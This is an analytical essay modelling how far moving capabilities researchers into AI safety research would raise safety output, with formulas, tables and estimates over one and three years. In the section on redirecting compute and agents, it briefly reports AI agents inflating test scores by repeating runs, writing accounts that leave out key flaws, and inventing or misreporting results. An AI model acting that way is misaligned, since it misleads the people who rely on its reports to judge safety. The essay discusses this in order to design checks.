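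Employment relative to no AI = (1 − σ) / (1 − (1 − r)σ)^(1/(1−β))

Fourie's benchmark values are 0.6 for β and 0.1 for r. When AI does half the tasks, the laboratory employs 2.2 times as many people as it did without AI. Employment peaks at about 6.5 times the original number when AI does 93% of the tasks, then falls to 2.5 times at 99% and zero at 100%. Extra people therefore stay useful until automation is nearly complete.

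The two-task example gives a much more pessimistic answer at a similar level of automation because it requires a full week of judgement for every project. Fourie's leader can spread the same judgement over more experiments and still gain something from each. His assumption fits production safeguards fairly well, since a team can launch thousands of automated attacks on a filter and look only at those that succeed. But in research on whether a model is hiding its goals, an experiment that nobody has thought about carefully may be worthless or give false reassurance.

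Little data exists to test the model. Fourie followed 2,279 lead researchers through December 2025 and found no detectable effect of AI on the size of their teams, but researchers only began using coding agents widely at the end of that year. He forecasts that teams in fields where AI can eventually do all the execution will be largest in about 2027 or 2028. The model also assumes a fixed supply of leaders, so it does not cover newcomers who learn to lead.

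When AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck is likely to move to later ones, such as testing and checking. In AI research, agents can run most of the tests, so progress should depend more on computing power and on people's time to interpret results. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes an Anthropic researcher who said that code was no longer a limit, but ideas and computing power still were. The safety organisations that MATS interviewed in 2025 expected much the same shift.

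### Learning a field with agents

Agents should shorten the early stage of learning to do safety research. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, both author teams were impressed by the agents' literature reviews. A newcomer can ask an agent to explain a paper, reproduce its main experiment and find out why the code fails, which would otherwise take a colleague's time. This would raise a and also lower c, the incumbent time that each newcomer uses.

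Research taste should also develop faster if newcomers can try more projects. The earlier estimate was that an experienced researcher needs two or three attempts of six months to a year each. If agents cut each attempt to three months, three attempts would take nine months. But newcomers also have to find out whether their answers mattered, which still depends on experienced colleagues or on waiting to see whether a method works on the next generation of models.

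Fourie raises the opposite possibility, that automating execution could prevent people from learning judgement if they learn it by doing that work themselves. A newcomer who spends a week finding out why an experiment failed may learn which results to distrust, but may not learn this if an agent repairs the experiment in ten minutes. Fourie also cites a field study which found that AI raises the productivity of less experienced workers most. But that study was about customer support, where a company already knows what a good answer looks like and an AI system can pass it on.

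Newcomers will probably find it hard to judge agents' work in a field they do not know. Kirgis and colleagues had AI systems review the agents' papers. The AI reviewers mentioned many of the flaws that the human experts found, but listed the fatal ones alongside many minor ones, and one recommended accepting early drafts. The experts knew which flaws mattered because they had worked on the same question for months. A newcomer given five conflicting reviews would have little basis for choosing between them. Reading the agents' write-ups carefully would not be enough either, since Owen and Bye found that the write-ups in Epoch's test were not directly untrue but left out that the methods were old, useless or both.

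There is too little evidence to calculate the net effect on q, but q needs some adjustment because p comes mainly from papers published before 2015. In the two-task example, agents multiply the relative output of a newcomer with slower judgement by about two thirds. Faster learning would offset some of that reduction, and current agents automate less of most safety projects than the example assumes. A reasonable guess is that agents multiply q by 0.5 to 1.1, with a middle value of 0.8. The low end applies to people who mostly carry out other people's plans, and the high end requires newcomers to gain more from agents than incumbents do.

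Fast AI progress also limits the value of a newcomer's later years. Cotra points out that if AI-driven acceleration keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. By then, a capabilities researcher who moved today would have reached about 60% of their lasting level of output. Such extrapolations often fail, but they are a reason to move people who can contribute within months rather than people who need two years to learn.

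### Redirecting compute and agents instead of people

A company could leave its capabilities researchers where they are and give its existing safety teams more computing power, some of it for running agents. This avoids several problems with moving people. Nobody has to agree to a new job, nobody leaves when a pause ends, and the company can make the change in a day.

It also looks cheap. The $3,000 limit on model use in the study by Kirgis and colleagues compares with about $21,000 for six days of an average Anthropic employee, at the company's reported spending of $106,920 a month. (The $3,000 does not include the GPUs for experiments, and an employee might have written a paper that somebody accepted.)

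The earlier estimates roughly imply that doubling the whole safety field's computing power would raise its output by about 16%, given an exponent of 0.22 on computing power. Doubling the number of people without adding computing power would raise output by about 13%, if each newcomer contributes half as much as an incumbent and λ is 0.3. The difference is within the uncertainty of the estimates, but doubling computing power might only require raising safety's share of a company's research computing from 5% to 10%. The exponent of 0.22 comes from guesses about computing power for experiments. The true figure is probably higher now that the same chips can also run agents that write the code.

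Even with AI research agents, people who can choose questions and check answers remain scarce. Agents need little mentoring in the usual sense, but someone has to review their work, and the people best able to do that are the incumbents who would have mentored newcomers. A thousand agents may also duplicate one another's work more than a thousand people would, because copies of one model are likely to start from similar ideas. Trammell's ceiling on parallel work was mainly a concern about automated researchers, and it applies more to them than to a few thousand redirected people.

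One reason to rely on agents anyway is that safety research may otherwise fall behind. AISI warns that AI-driven research could advance capabilities faster than people can assess the risks and develop safeguards. If capabilities teams become ten times as productive and safety teams do not, no plausible transfer of staff will close the gap. Agents are also improving faster than informed people expected, so their failures on open-ended questions may not last long. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

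One main objection is that agents help most where a program can score the result, which is more often possible in capabilities research than in safety research, so the same agents may widen the gap between the two. The other is that a safety team with many agents and few experienced people would be tempted to work on whatever is easiest to score.

The other objection is that the systems doing the research may have the faults that the research is meant to find. Transcripts from Epoch's test show that both models recognised that repeating runs would falsely inflate their scores, but repeated them anyway. A system that does this to look successful at training might also overstate how well a safety method works, which could lead a company to release a dangerous model. More reassuringly, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind, and the main agent caught all five cases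 they found in which its assistants had invented or misreported results.

Checking can reduce this risk but not eliminate it. A company can rerun an agent's experiments from scratch, have a different company's model review them, or plant known faults in a model and see whether the agent finds them. Capabilities researchers could do much of this work soon after they arrive, because it mostly requires experience with training runs. Checking would be a better use of their time than running experiments that agents can already run, as long as experienced safety researchers decide what the experiments should test.

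## An estimate of the total

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, made the closest earlier attempt to quantify the effect of moving machine learning professionals into safety research. In 2023 it published models for comparing programmes by how much safety research each one causes.

### The Center for AI Safety's models

*Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) uses quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) to measure the benefit of a prize, a workshop and a social event at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. One QARY is 2,000 hours of research done now by a machine learning research scientist of average ability who is at peak productivity and stays in AI. The topic must be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making models resist inputs designed to fool them. The same number of hours of other research counts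 for more or less, depending on who does it, when, and on what topic.

The expected number of QARYs from one person is

QARYs = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫ (labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

where the integral runs over 60 years. Scientist-equivalence is a weight for the type of job. The benefit of a programme is the total with it minus the total without it.

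For comparison, the models include a simple grant that pays a scientist to spend one year studying trojans (behaviour hidden in an AI model that only a certain trigger sets off) instead of a topic with no relevance to safety. The scientist has ten times the average ability, and trojans count as ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, which gives 1 × 10 × 10 = 100 QARYs. Research a year from now counts for 20% less than research today, so work spread over the year is worth about 90% of its full value. The scientist is also not quite at peak productivity, which lowers the total slightly further, to 84 QARYs, at a cost of $500,000.

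Nearly all of that total comes from weighting ability and relevance at ten each. With average ability, the grant would yield 8.4 QARYs, and with average relevance as well, only 0.84. Both weights are judgements, and the document describes its assumptions as "first-pass guesses". According to the document, two plausible views about relevance could lead to results that differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

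The weights for job types matter just as much for redirection. A professor counts as ten scientists and an engineer as a tenth of one, so the same grant to an engineer would yield 8.4 QARYs. That seems too low, since small safety organisations told MATS in 2024 that machine learning engineers were their second choice when hiring. Small effects, estimated by judgment, can also add up to large totals. The social event cost $5,200 and supposedly produced 150 QARYs, more than the scientist's year, by slightly changing what several hundred people would work on for years afterwards. One reader was surprised that an evening could be worth half a QARY per guest.

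The published description has no pivot penalty. Productivity changes over a career but not when someone changes subject, so the scientist is fully productive on trojans from the first day. If the scientist's lasting proficiency were 0.8 and they averaged 0.3 of that level over the first year, the 84 QARYs would fall to about 20. If equally able mentors also spent an eighth of their time on the scientist, the net gain would be about 10 QARYs.

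There is no crowding term either, so twice as many participants produce twice as many QARYs. The 20% discount reflects crowding indirectly, because its main justification is that topics are more neglected early on. But the discount is the same whether ten people or 3,000 join at once.

QARYs are useful for comparing a conference party with a research grant. Comparing a newcomer with an incumbent when both study trojans is easier, because the weight for relevance is the same for both and cancels out.

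### From an example to the estimated ranges

Total output is ((L + N(q − c)) / L)^λ, where q = s × p × a × r. Suppose 600 newcomers join 600 incumbents and λ is 0.55. If s, p and r are each 0.8 and a averages 0.5 over the first year, q is about 0.26. With c at 0.1, the newcomers add as much labour as 94 incumbents, and output rises by about 8%. In a later year, when a is 1 and c is 0, the increase is about 26%.

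These inputs are round numbers, and most are too favourable for people whose company reassigns them. The next table gives the ranges from the earlier estimates. The range for p comes from multiplying the effect of changing subject (0.45 to 1) by the effect of selection (0.6 to 1).

| Factor, for reassigned staff | Unfavourable | Middle | Favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| s, share who move and stay | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.8 |
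| p, lasting proficiency | 0.27 | 0.64 | 1.0 |
| r, share of work that bears on safety | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| a after one year | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| a after three years | 0.8 | 0.95 | 1.0 |
| Effect of AI agents on q | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Incumbent time per person, late in year 1 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Incumbent time per person, year 3 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| λ, if computing power grows too | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.7 |
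| L, number of incumbents | 1,500 | 1,000 | 750 |

After one year, q is 0.65 × 0.64 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.14, using the middle values. Some of the intended newcomers never arrive and others soon leave, so c, averaged over all of them, is about 0.08, and q − c is 0.06. After three years, q is 0.22 and c is 0.03, so q − c is 0.19. At that point, about five reassigned researchers add as much labour as one incumbent.

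With the middle values, 600 newcomers cause a loss of about 1% over the whole first year, instead of the 8% gain in the example. The example assumed that newcomers average half of their lasting output in that year, but 30% is more likely, and supervising them takes the most time when they produce the least.

### Results for 100, 600 and 3,000 newcomers

The next table shows how much higher the field's yearly rate of output would be at one and three years after the move, compared with a field that nobody had joined. It is for reassigned staff whose computing power moves with them, in a field of 1,000. All the factors are unlikely to be at the same end of their ranges at once, so the low and high columns move each one only halfway from its middle value to the end. (L stays at 1,000.)

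| Newcomers | Time since the move | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 year | −0.2% | +0.3% | +1.6% |
| 100 | 3 years | +0.2% | +1.0% | +2.6% |
| 600 | 1 year | −1.1% | +1.9% | +9.4% |
| 600 | 3 years | +1.3% | +6.1% | +15% |
| 3,000 | 1 year | −5.7% | +9.3% | +43% |
| 3,000 | 3 years | +6.4% | +28% | +67% |

After three years, 600 newcomers would lower output by 0.6% if every factor were at the pessimistic end of its range, and raise it by 31% if every factor were at the optimistic end. Even the 31% is only about half the 60% by which headcount would grow.

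The results for 3,000 newcomers are too optimistic because they hold only if everyone has a mentor. At the middle value of s, about 2,400 people would arrive, including those who soon leave, but 1,000 incumbents could probably mentor only about 750 of them. If the others never find a mentor, use none of the incumbents' time and produce half as much as they would with one, the central result after three years falls from 28% to 21%.

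The gain would shrink more if the researchers moved without the computing power. With λ at 0.3, 600 newcomers would produce a gain of 3.3% after three years instead of 6.1%, and 3,000 would produce 14% instead of 28%.

### Which factors matter most

Varying one factor at a time, while keeping the rest at their middle values, shows where better evidence would help most. The table gives the gain from 600 reassigned researchers after three years, with a central result of 6.1%.

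| Factor varied over its full range | Unfavourable end | Favourable end |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting proficiency, p | 2.0% | 9.9% |
| Effect of AI agents | 3.4% | 8.7% |
| Share of work that bears on safety, r | 4.1% | 8.1% |
| Number of incumbents, L | 4.1% | 8.0% |
| Crowding exponent, λ | 4.4% | 7.8% |
| Share who move and stay, s | 4.7% | 7.4% |
| Incumbents' time, c | 5.1% | 7.1% |
| Progress in learning, a | 5.0% | 6.4% |

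Lasting proficiency matters most, and its range is wide because it covers both what people lose by changing subject and how good the transferred people were to begin with. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* offers a rough check on the first part. It compares each researcher with themselves at other times, and finds that becoming one standard deviation more specialised went with about 26% more citations per paper. Losing the same amount of specialisation would leave 1 / 1.257, or about 0.8, of the original citations per paper. That equals the middle value of p before selection, but the match may be a coincidence, since nobody knows how many standard deviations separate capabilities from safety research. The gain from specialising was smaller for people later in their careers, so experienced researchers may lose less.

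The evidence from machine learning after 2012 seems to support a p above 1, because researchers who stuck to their old topics had less impact. But Bao and colleagues found that this gap in impact grew gradually over the decade. If safety research works the same way, the benefit of moving would mostly come after the three years covered here.

The estimate is also sensitive to λ, and the range in the table applies only if computing power grows along with the number of people. If total computing power stays the same, λ is between 0.15 and 0.45, and the gain is between 1.6% and 4.9%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect the lower half of that range. It measures growth in research effort by weighting the growth of each input by its share of spending, and cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third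 of the cost of training models. If only the number of people grows, λ is then a third of 0.55, or 0.18, and 600 newcomers raise output by 2%. Much safety research needs less computing power than training a model does, so 2% is probably too low for the field as a whole.

Other published values would also lower the result. Sequeira and Neves found an average of about 0.2 across many studies, which would make the gain 2.2%. But estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured research effort by labour, as the formula does here. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, uses 0.4 for software research in one calculation and 0.14 in the next, which give gains of 4.4% and 1.5%. The use of such different values in one model shows that this quantity is poorly known.

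The estimate also depends on who counts as an incumbent. Erdil and colleagues point out that in a new field, a narrow count of researchers can grow much faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base. Adding 600 newcomers is a large expansion if L includes only people on specialised safety teams, but a small one if it includes everyone at AI companies and universities who does some safety work. With McAleese's count of about 600 incumbents, the central gain would be 10%.

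The factors that depend on time matter more early. After one year, the central estimate of the gain from 600 newcomers is 1.9%. Varying the incumbents' time gives a range of 0.6% to 3.8%, and varying *a* gives 0.4% to 3.4%. A plan for a short pause should therefore focus mainly on supervision and training.

Across all three routes, the share who stay (s) could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, which would move the result from about 1% to 8.3%. The share looks fairly unimportant in the table only because the table covers just reassignment.

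### A few exceptional people

If p matters most, moving a few very good people may achieve more than moving many average ones. Suppose that 20 capabilities researchers from the top tenth by ability volunteer, and that ability is distributed like research funding, where the top tenth of lead scientists receive four times the average. Changing subject reduces their p to 4 × 0.8, or 3.2. With the middle values of s, r and a for volunteers, and no reduction for AI agents because these people have good judgement, q is about 2.2 after three years.

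The 20 people would then add as much labour as 43 incumbents and raise output by 2.3%. A company would have to reassign about 230 typical researchers to add that much labour. If the 20 came from the top 1%, who receive 11 times the average funding, p would be 8.8 and output would rise by 6.4%, slightly more than it would from reassigning 600 researchers.

Ability probably varies less than this inside AI companies. If the 20 people were only 2.5 times as good as their average colleague, the gain would be 1.5%, which is still more than 100 reassigned researchers would add. But the value of λ may understate what people like this would contribute, because someone who opens a new line of research duplicates less of their colleagues' work than someone who joins an existing one.

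Past success in capabilities research is an imperfect guide to who would do good safety research. A trial period would help, but in late 2025 some organisations told MATS that even three-month projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. Some suggested four-week trials instead, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many candidates. A company could run such trials with its own staff before making any transfer permanent.

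### What the formula leaves out

The formula multiplies averages, which gives the right answer only if the factors are unrelated. Suppose half of the reassigned researchers are keen and capable, with an s of 0.9, a p of 1 and an r of 0.9, and the other half have an s of 0.4, a p of 0.28 and an r of 0.5. The averages are the middle values in the table, and their product is 0.29. But multiplying within each half and then averaging gives 0.43, because most of those who stay are keen and capable. The gain from 600 newcomers after three years would then be 9.4% instead of 6.1%. If the capable half were the ones who left, perhaps because they had better offers elsewhere, the gain would be 4.9%.

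AI agents may strengthen such links. MATS also heard that senior engineers get much more out of AI coding tools than junior ones, who often accept bad code without noticing. If the same is true of research, people with a high p also gain the most from agents, so one average multiplier understates the difference between newcomers.

The estimate also leaves out breakthroughs, which is a larger omission. A method that reliably showed whether a model was hiding its goals would make many other safety researchers more productive. If it raised the output of a field of 1,000 by 10%, it would add as much as about 190 extra incumbents would. By comparison, 600 reassigned researchers add as much labour as 113 incumbents after three years. More people presumably make a breakthrough more likely, but nobody can say by how much. Given the pivot penalty, it would be unwise to expect newcomers to produce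 more than their share of them.

The formula also leaves out the mentoring that some newcomers would later do. Of 600 reassigned people, about 390 would stay. If one in five of them could supervise others after two years, the field would gain 78 mentors and could take 234 more newcomers each year, on top of the 750 or so that incumbents can already supervise. If the expansion is permanent, this added capacity could eventually matter more than the newcomers' own research. It would produce nothing if the transfer ends before they are ready to supervise or if nobody pays for the people they could train.

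Finally, the estimate leaves out the harm that poor safety research can do, because none of the factors in q can fall below zero. A flawed test might convince a company that a dangerous model is safe, or a method meant for safety might mainly help to build more capable systems. If one in ten of the 390 who stay did enough damage to cancel out the work of an average incumbent, the total gain would fall by 39 incumbents' worth of output, or about a third. The true share could be much smaller, and incumbents do harmful work too. But newcomers without supervision seem more likely to make such mistakes, and a large transfer would leave many of them unsupervised.

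### If a moved researcher counted as a full one

In the central estimate, a planned move of 600 people into a field of 1,000 raises safety research by about 6% after three years. Plans for redirection often consider only the number of people, which would imply a 60% increase. Crowding explains part of the difference, since even 600 more fully trained safety researchers would raise output by only about 30%. The rest arises because the people who were meant to move add, on average, about a fifth as much labour as existing safety researchers.

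The next table compares the three routes, using the middle values for each and a plausible number of people. The last column gives each person's total net contribution over the first three years, before accounting for crowding. If every newcomer counted as a full researcher from the start, that column would show 36 months in each row.

| Route | Newcomers | Output after 1 year | Output after 3 years | Months of incumbent work per newcomer |
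|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching by choice | 100 | +1.2% | +2.5% | 9 |
| Reassignment within a company | 600 | +1.9% | +6.1% | 3 |
| Pause, with people free to choose their next job | 3,000 | +7.9% | +18% | 2 |

The figure for a pause is low mainly because three quarters of the people it frees would not stay in safety research. Those who stayed would each contribute about nine months, roughly as much as each volunteer who stays. A pause frees so many people that it still has the largest total effect, provided somebody funds jobs and computing power for them.

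Over three years, a reassigned researcher contributes about 9% as much as an incumbent. Most of the newcomer's output comes late in that period, so the share falls to 7% if research loses 20% of its value with each year of delay, as the Center for AI Safety assumes.

Even in the third year, reassigned staff would count as full researchers only if their lasting proficiency were about three times that of the average incumbent. Volunteers would need to be about 1.9 times as proficient as the average incumbent. A few people may well be that good, but there is no evidence that hundreds are.
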